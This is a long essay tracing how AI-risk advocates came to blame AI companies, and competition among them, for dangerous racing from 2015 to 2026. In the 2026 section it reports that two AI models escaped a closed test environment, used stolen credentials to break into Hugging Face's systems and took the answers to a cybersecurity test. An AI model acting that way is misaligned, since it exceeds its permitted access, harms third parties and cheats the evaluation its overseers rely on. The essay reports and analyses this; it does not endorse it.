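Two months later Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about starting a lab. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly no one could. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's own replies.

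Rivalry with DeepMind, then the leading AI lab and owned by Google, shaped OpenAI from its first day. On the morning of OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer, and proposed raising salaries. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and told his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best people. Two years later he thought OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google, and called for immediate and dramatic action.

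The founders worried most about who would win. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of Musk's co-founders, wrote to him to object that the control he wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people do). All of the founders worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one. This worry differs from the racing diagnosis because fearing a particular winner gives people a reason to speed up, while those who think the race itself is dangerous want everybody to slow down.

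The founders did worry about accidents too. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He wanted more work on safety than the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. But in the same email he predicted that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nobody has solved it nearly nine years later, but for anyone who expected a solution that soon, who wins would be the larger question.

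These emails are better evidence of motive than a press release because their writers were not addressing the public, but they are still a selection. Musk sued OpenAI, saying it had chosen profit over the public good, and OpenAI (2024) released some of the messages to show that he had wanted a for-profit company himself. Altman was also trying to recruit Musk in his first emails, so he may have exaggerated the threat from Google.

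### A promise to stop racing

The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, openly stated the concern that late-stage AGI development could end up "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

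The promise applied only to a careful rival, and OpenAI would presumably judge who was careful. It did not cover a reckless rival, the kind that makes a race dangerous. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Under these clauses, OpenAI would keep competing at the front until a careful rival had nearly won.

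In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later pointed to the clause as a sign of good incentives. Altman (2026) does not repeat it in *Our principles*. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a looser commitment than a promise to stop competing.

### Cooperation between companies

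*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave the fullest early account of a race between companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI, which Brundage had joined after he commented on Bostrom. They argued that competition could turn safety into a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by taking less care.

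Their model compares a company's expected payoffs from being careful and from being careless, given how likely its rival is to be careful. To use invented numbers, suppose a careful company earns 10 if its rival is also careful and 0 if its rival is careless. A careless company earns 12 against a careful rival and 4 against a careless one, minus any fine for carelessness.

| Fine | Careless company earns, rival careful | Careless company earns, rival careless | When being careful pays |
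|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | Never |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | If the rival is more likely than not to be careful |
| 5 | 7 | −1 | Always |

Without a fine, trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would be careful would still earn 12 by cutting corners and only 10 by being careful. Trust starts to matter in the second row, where cheating is less profitable, and is unnecessary in the third.

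Askell and colleagues named five things that favor cooperation: trust, a bigger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is careless alone, and a bigger loss when everyone is careless. They thought drug companies, which also profit from being early, probably don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers had already raised the minimum standard to one most people accept. AI companies faced little of this pressure in 2019. They recommended regulation and other incentives, joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny, and correcting the belief that the companies' interests conflict more than they do.

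They described their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, because being first in AI may bring no great advantage, and without one the pressure to hurry is weak. They also believed that many companies would prefer to be safer than competition allowed, and noted that a company could underinvest in safety without ever deciding to. Their version of the racing diagnosis blames competitive pressure almost exclusively.

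### Why so few accused the companies in public

Advocates spoke publicly about arms races but seldom accused AI companies of neglecting safety to beat each other. CNAS (2021), a Washington defense think tank, quotes an earlier warning that a "global AI arms race" would follow if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 committed the many researchers who signed them to avoiding an arms race.

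Several of them wrote that they were wary of the subject because talk of a race could help bring one about. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the race narrative as a risk in addition to that of a real race, which would encourage corner-cutting and conflict. They looked for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would foster collaboration. Heather Roff warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that describing technological competition in military terms could lead to policies that escalate rivalry between states. Askell and colleagues gave similar advice about companies. They urged people not to add to needlessly adversarial rhetoric, because trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing.

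OpenAI's emails contain a small example of competition influencing its founders. In July 2017, Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and laid out a path from nonprofit to for-profit to government project. The story can't have been the main cause of the for-profit plan, because the founders had discussed a for-profit structure with Musk the week before, but it gave them one more argument for going faster.

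Restraint by a few academics didn't stop talk of an arms race. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, found that such rhetoric about the United States and China had become more prominent over the previous five years, despite warnings that it was polarizing and bad for safety.

A less flattering explanation is that many people in the field worked at the labs or hoped to influence them, and didn't want to lose their access. These ties are well documented, and not only for the *Concrete Problems* researchers. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on Altman's account that a potential donor called "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, was annoyed by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. He was using a private conversation about money to influence OpenAI, without criticizing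 it publicly. In June 2015 Altman was planning a public letter on regulation, but he proposed waiting to release it until the new lab was under way, according to an email from the lawsuit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

The idea that these ties kept people quiet about racing is conjecture. Askell and colleagues published a long paper on competitive pressure under OpenAI's name, which is partial evidence against it. Employment may have affected whom they blamed more than whether they spoke. There was also little to accuse anyone of. In July 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with 55 people, and its best-known project was a system that was learning to play a video game.

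### Cause or circumstance?

These writers gave competition different weight, as their arguments show when applied to a single developer with no rivals and all the time it wants. For Yudkowsky, such a developer could still easily destroy the world, so a race would only add to an existing danger. Bostrom's main argument, about machines that competently pursue the wrong goal, doesn't depend on a second project either. For Shulman and Armstrong, the lone developer would very probably succeed. In their account the race causes the danger, because without it the technical problem would be hard but survivable.

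Askell and colleagues put only part of the blame on competition. Even without rivals, they wrote, a company may be overconfident about its system, its customers can't judge how safe the product is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. They argued that competition makes all of these problems worse. They were writing about AI in general, including biased software and self-driving cars, so their paper doesn't settle how a lone developer of superintelligence would fare.

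The published texts blamed states, or a situation that would push any company the same way. The people who singled out one company were its competitors, writing privately, and they responded by founding another lab to build advanced AI first.

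## When and why did advocates begin to blame the companies?

Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, advocates began to ask for AI development to slow down or stop, and many also began to blame AI companies for the danger. The wish to slow AI down came first and grew out of disappointment with alignment research. Most of the blame came in 2023, when companies were openly competing to sell chatbots.

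### The taboo on slowing AI down

Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the likely effects of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The essay collected arguments she had been making in conversation for months. In a mock dialogue, people afraid of AI spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then give up because it is too hard. They also refuse to try to stop anyone from building a bad one, because that would require coordinating a lot of people.

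Grace thought her colleagues were far too pessimistic about politics, since societies often hold back valuable technologies. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, and US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year.

Grace also described why the subject had been close to taboo. A common objection was that asking for slower progress would be "defecting" against the people who build AI, because they were friends of the safety community and their goodwill might make the labs more careful. Grace replied that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, and that it isn't cooperation if the worried side always gives way. The objection supports the suspicion that ties to the labs discouraged criticism, though for earlier years this is only a conjecture.

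Another objection was that slowing down would mean losing an arms race. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each own ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose everything.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Only you build | Both build | Only your rival builds | Your best choice |
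|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Build only if your rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

If neither player builds, both score zero in every row. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45% and never is when it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, so the thresholds don't apply to real AI. But the game shows that the harder alignment is, the weaker a company's excuse that its rivals forced it to build, because an executive who expects near-certain disaster gains nothing by causing it first.

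Grace made this argument without accusing anyone. She guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important lab leaders would slow AI down considerably, so she regarded them mainly as people to persuade.

### "Locked in an out-of-control race"

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. One sentence cites both corporate racing and technical difficulty, describing labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build ever stronger systems that nobody, including their makers, can explain, predict or reliably control.

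The words "locked in" suggest that competitive pressure drives the labs, and the rest of the sentence blames technical difficulty. The signers didn't explain how the two are connected, but their remedy makes sense only if haste is a large part of the problem. They wanted labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, six months would achieve little, and he replied in *Time* magazine that a pause wasn't enough.

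Elsewhere the signers came closer to blaming people, writing that "unelected tech leaders" must not make decisions that could lead humanity to lose control of its civilization. But they also treated OpenAI as a company that already agreed with them in principle. They quoted its view that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit their growth, and replied that the time had come.

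No pause followed, and six months later the letter's organizer, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them. If competition traps every company, none is likely to pause voluntarily, which is presumably why the signers also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

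The investor Ian Hogarth (2023) was more personal in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an April essay in the Financial Times. After a dinner at which an AI researcher said that human-level AI was possible "from now onwards", Hogarth thought of his four-year-old child and went from shock to anger. He thought it wrong that a small group of private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. According to Gamson, this kind of anger depends on having people to blame, and Hogarth counted himself among them. He had backed more than 50 AI startups and owned a small stake in Anthropic.

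Hogarth called alignment "essentially an unsolved research problem", but he also reported that in 2021 the leading labs together employed fewer than 100 alignment researchers. They made up 2% of the staff at DeepMind, about 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic. These figures support the recklessness version, because companies choose whom they hire, and Anthropic's share shows that a different choice was possible. Yet Hogarth concluded that Anthropic was "locked in the same race", and he expected lab leaders to welcome government intervention. He wanted to turn the companies into an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and announced that he would no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race.

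### One organization, two messages

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no cause for the risk, named no company and proposed no policy. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

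Blaming no one served the statement's purpose. The center wanted to make it easier to voice concern and to show experts how many others shared it. Executives would not have signed a sentence about reckless companies, and their signatures were the most striking evidence that the fear was not a fringe view. They could sign this one without admitting fault or agreeing to change anything.

A few weeks later, the center's director and two colleagues were much more definite about the cause. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divided the danger into four sources: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AI that escapes control. They thought failure to stop the races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Controlling AI, the subject of the earliest warnings, was now one of four problems, though they still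 thought it needed more technical work than the others.

The advocates' evidence included recent remarks by executives. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today" at the launch of the company's AI search engine in February 2023. Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.

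Hendrycks and colleagues also cited older industrial disasters. Under pressure from foreign carmakers, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. Its gas tank could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to match Airbus with an updated plane, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can lead large, experienced companies to neglect safety, but not that it excuses the neglect. A jury found Ford liable. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless drew the same conclusion as the competitive-pressure version, that even companies wanting to take more care would probably give in to the pressure.

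They applied the same reasoning to governments. A military leader might accept a 10% chance of human extinction from automated weapons if the alternative seemed to be a 99% chance of losing a war.

### Accusations from inside the labs

The complaints became more specific in 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, left the company. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* links their departures to growing concern about OpenAI's safety practices. On 4 June, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously.

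In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", knew far more about their systems' dangers than they had to disclose, and used broad confidentiality agreements to silence staff. They did not mention a race. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels had failed.

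This complaint differs somewhat from the racing diagnosis, because a single company with no rivals could still have money to lose from oversight and secrets to protect. But it strengthens the recklessness version, because competition doesn't force a company to threaten former employees for criticizing it. The signers' jobs also gave them knowledge that outside critics lacked. They were hopeful about the technical problem and thought that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce the risks adequately.

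In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts graded AI companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta got an F. Grading makes sense only if companies can choose to do better, so the index fits the recklessness version more closely than the institute's 2023 letter did. In the July 2025 edition, however, no company scored above a D for existential safety, meaning readiness to keep control of human-level or more powerful AI. The grades could be low because every company is negligent, or because the technical problem is as hard as the difficulty diagnosis holds.

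### How MIRI reached a ban without changing its diagnosis

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, changed its proposed remedy for AI risk but kept its account of the cause. In December 2020, it conceded that the research program it began in 2017 had "largely failed". In its January 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

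MIRI wrote that "the primary reason" for its alarm was how little anyone understood about aligning such systems. Its reasoning went from difficulty to prohibition in three steps:

1. Nobody knows how to align an AI that is smarter than humans.
2. Researchers will very probably not learn how before somebody builds one.
3. A failure would kill everyone, so people must not build one until they know how.

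Speed matters in the second step, because research can only be too slow compared with something else. But it doesn't matter who is racing or why. A defender of the strategy wrote in the discussion under the update that they would be much less eager for government intervention without the premise that alignment would take too long.

Another reader objected to that premise because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the problem, many with similar assumptions, so their failure proved little. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, also disagreed. She thought MIRI was best at research, and expected more from persuading lab leaders than from seeking substantial regulation in the next few years.

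In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI summarized its goal as "Shut it Down". Its main audience was policymakers, who MIRI thought would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI would not invest in protests, though some of its staff took part in them. In its end-of-year update that December, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

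Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website contains perhaps the clearest statement of the view that technical difficulty is to blame. Its page *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* rejects an international research project like the one Hogarth wanted, because people know so little that "it doesn't matter who's in charge". Another page, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, contrasts the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who neglected careful manuals for a well-understood machine, with AI engineers, who have no comparable science to draw on.

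But Yudkowsky and Soares also blame the companies. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete, as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests did, and that even the more cautious AI companies are reckless. It criticizes Amodei for comparing AI to cars and airplanes before Congress even though he puts the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10–25%. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that no team using modern methods could succeed, but they add that the existing companies would bungle the job even if it were possible.

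The advocates' accusation follows from their view that the problem is technically difficult. In his early work, Yudkowsky wrote that ignorance need not be deadly if researchers recognized it and declined to switch the machine on. In his view, companies that carry on after being warned are no longer making an innocent mistake. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines the charges, describing companies as "racing to create artificial superintelligence, while having no idea what they're doing". The page has a pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people pledge to do the same, and it shows 1,056 pledges.

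### A prohibition that blamed hardly anyone

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 doesn't fit a simple shift from blaming technical difficulty to blaming companies, since such a shift should have made later statements more accusatory. Like the earlier pause letter, it came from the Future of Life Institute, but its demand doesn't include the word "race". The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

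The first condition follows directly from the view that AI risk comes from technical difficulty. The second concerns democratic consent, which the pause letter had raised in its line about tech leaders. The statement mentions companies only in its introductory paragraph, which is reproduced in the commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. In that paragraph, the signers observe that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within a decade. This identifies who is trying to build superintelligence but does not accuse them of neglecting safety.

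The demand had grown since 2023 from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date, even though the blame had weakened. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 again describes companies racing to deploy AI, so the institute had not dropped that diagnosis. It seems to have used different language for different coalitions.

### The critics who blamed capitalism

Writers on the left had blamed corporations years before the pause letter. In a December 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's companies resembled the machine Silicon Valley feared, which pursues one goal regardless of what it destroys. Chiang didn't think superintelligence was a real threat, but the journalist Garrison Lovely took the danger of extinction seriously in the socialist magazine Jacobin in January 2024 and linked it to companies' pursuit of profit.

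Advocates could therefore have blamed corporations long before they did. One obstacle was that many people who already blamed corporations rejected the rest of the advocates' case. Hogarth reported that when the pause letter appeared, the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called existentially dangerous AI "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital. Advocates had doubts about such allies too. In a later review included in *Let's think* (2022), a copy of Grace's essay on the Alignment Forum, a reader thought it would be easy to make progress by joining with people who cared little about extinction, but found it hard to be in an alliance without confusing its beliefs with one's own.

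The usual reply to the critique of capitalism is that states race too, including non-capitalist ones. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without shareholders, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how it and the United States kept adding to their arsenals although neither wanted the resulting danger. Abolishing private AI companies would not stop governments from competing in the same way.

This reply shows that a race can happen without a profit motive, but profit can still be the main cause of a particular race. Hogarth thought that money was driving the race in 2023 and that states were contributing to it. DeepMind raised $23 million in 2012, when it was the only startup of its kind. By 2023, at least eight organizations had raised $20 billion between them. Hogarth also found it hard to interest other investors in alignment, because venture capital rewarded new capabilities more. The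 critique of capitalism is therefore more convincing as an explanation of who led the race in those years than as a prediction that public ownership would end it.

### Four explanations for the shift

The competition that followed ChatGPT best explains why advocates began to blame companies in 2023. The pause letter's signers referred to the events of "recent months", Hogarth dated the surge of money to ChatGPT's release, and Hendrycks and colleagues quoted Microsoft's executives. Advocates could now cite product launches and executives' own words, whereas a few years earlier they would have had to accuse companies of something they might do in the future.

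Companies drew some blame before ChatGPT. In passages from 2022 that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that leaders of large AI projects, such as Facebook's research lab, openly disdained talk of safety. He made this point to explain why restraint by the more careful labs would only delay the disaster. In his view, Facebook's attitude made the problem harder to escape, but the underlying cause was still that nobody could align the AI.

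Slow progress on alignment better explains why advocates wanted to stop AI development than why they blamed the companies. MIRI had lost faith in its main research program two years before ChatGPT. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard", which blames everyone rather than the companies in particular. He saw no political way out at the time. MIRI said that ChatGPT and the public's unexpectedly sensible reaction to warnings later made government action seem more possible, so the product race helped change what MIRI proposed to do about the problem, but not what it thought the problem was.

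The departures and disclosures of 2024 changed what advocates could accuse companies of, though they came too late to have started the shift. The pause letter's signers had described a race that anyone could see, whereas the employees described confidentiality agreements and weak disclosure from experience. The employees' evidence concerned how particular companies behaved, which the recklessness version depends on, unlike the competitive-pressure version.

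Advocates may have begun to blame companies partly because a public campaign needs an opponent, as Gamson's theory suggests, but the documents don't show that this started the shift. Hogarth's anger and the appeal to march against companies with "no idea what they're doing" are consistent with the theory. However, MIRI's communications strategy explains at length how MIRI meant to persuade people and does not propose making companies the enemy, although an organization might not publish such a decision. The Superintelligence Statement also contains less blame than the pause letter, yet more than 134,000 people have signed it, about four times as many as signed the letter. The two petitions differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't rule out the theory.

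Executives also made themselves easier to blame by agreeing with the warnings. Altman said in early 2023 that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us". He signed the extinction statement that May, while OpenAI continued to build more powerful models. The 2024 employee letter cited the companies' own acknowledgments of the risk. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questioned whether stopping is as hard as people suppose, observing that four of the people apparently unable to resist the arms race were themselves saying that AI posed a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

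## Is racing the fault of particular companies or of the competition between them?

In 2026, executives and researchers at the leading AI companies began saying publicly that they were in a race no company could safely leave. Their critics, including a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, replied that the companies were racing by choice. Both sides thought competition was making AI more dangerous, but they disagreed about who was at fault. That disagreement separates the competitive-pressure version of the racing diagnosis from the recklessness version.

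Much of the alarm concerned *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing and training their successors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed on 4 June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two models escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

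### The view from inside the companies

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need to buy time. But they said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole frontier together, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

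The list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. One rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

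The claim about pressure means something different depending on who signed it. A junior engineer at OpenAI can't slow the company down, but Amodei can slow Anthropic at least a little, so in his case the claim partly explains his own decisions. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signers were too gentle for people who believed their product might destroy civilization. He wrote that if engineers disagreed that badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

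Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. He called pacing "in everyone's interest". He said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". It had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, he said, so the company had already slowed down alone, at least briefly.

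In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer because AI could help build its next generation. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He didn't treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

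Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two require cooperation, and he noted that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination because of legal obstacles.

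Amodei also defended having ignored earlier calls to pause. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted a pause for experiments, but the signers of the 2023 pause letter mainly wanted time to write shared safety rules, which companies could have started writing with weaker models.

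In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He added that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued that the companies' own account of the problem was a reason not to let them police themselves.

### Pachocki's two diagnoses

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), blamed both technical difficulty and racing. In a passage that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Given the stakes, racing ahead at all costs seemed "absurd" to him.

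Wallstreetcn's detailed Chinese summary, *RSI真的来了！* ("Recursive self-improvement is really here!"), sets out his technical reasons. Developers can reward a model for good conduct, but the lesson may not carry over to situations outside its training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obeyed a rule against manipulating people but treated hacking a company as acceptable. Developers can also hope that a model absorbs good values from the text it learns from, but a model under heavy pressure to solve hard problems may learn to reason its way around them. OpenAI's main safeguard was reading what models write while they reason, which was becoming less reliable.

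On this account, speed is dangerous because alignment is difficult, and competition makes it hard to slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki commits OpenAI to holding back further scaling on its own when necessary, but says that it can't solve the problem alone and that someone must enforce common safety standards. According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI had already held back a training effort to leave computing power for automated alignment research, even though it expected the effort to produce another jump in mathematics.

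On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI agents now did three days' work for every day its human researchers did. Pachocki argued that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was the need for defenses against other AI systems. A critic writing in Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us") saw a contradiction, replying that if a company argues both that it must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen.

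The same critic objected to Pachocki's description of AI as grown, not designed, because it shifts responsibility away from the developers. People choose the training data and the objective, and they can stop the training. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make the results easier to predict. The critic also wanted China to keep its own pace, and so had a reason to dismiss American calls for restraint.

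### Coxon's resignation

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he thought that preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

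Coxon's most damaging claim, in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), is that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who speak carefully to the press express the same fear in private. He denied that this was marketing. He had also quit two months before any of his Anthropic stock was due to vest, he told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), so he gained nothing from making the company's technology sound powerful.

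Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the fear. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But he believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", although it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The two largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon considered it irresponsible to continue without a plan, while Hubinger described the lack of one as an unsolved problem that well-meaning people were working on.

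The recklessness version depends on showing that company leaders knew about the danger, and after these exchanges the case that they knew was strong. But that isn't enough to show that they could have acted differently.

### A coalition against one company

On 18 November, as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had got Amodei to sign its 2023 statement on extinction risk by blaming nobody for that risk. The signers of the new statement accuse his company, Anthropic, of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

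They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because, in their view, it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. They accuse it of hypocrisy as much as of causing danger, so most of their criticism would not apply to a company that raced just as fast but never talked about safety.

The list of signers is unusually broad. It includes Nate Soares and the leaders of PauseAI, a protest group, but also Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement that worries about extinction, also signed, as did the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The signers also include two co-founders of other AI companies, Igor Babuschkin of xAI, an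 Anthropic rival, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked.

These people disagree about what the problem is. Someone who wants faster AI can object to Anthropic's political power without thinking that it is building AI too quickly. The text they signed allows for this because it mentions both the concentration of power and the loss of human control. Gamson's argument that anger needs a concrete target helps explain how such a coalition could form, but the signatures are poor evidence that Verdon and Soares agree about what makes AI dangerous.

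In the Future of Life Institute's statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies. In 2023 he had said that executives were locked in a race to the bottom. The institute argues that Anthropic has been working toward self-improving AI all along, citing a leaked 2023 investor pitch that promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" and the company's 2026 disclosure that Claude wrote over 90% of its own code. It also objects that Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development.

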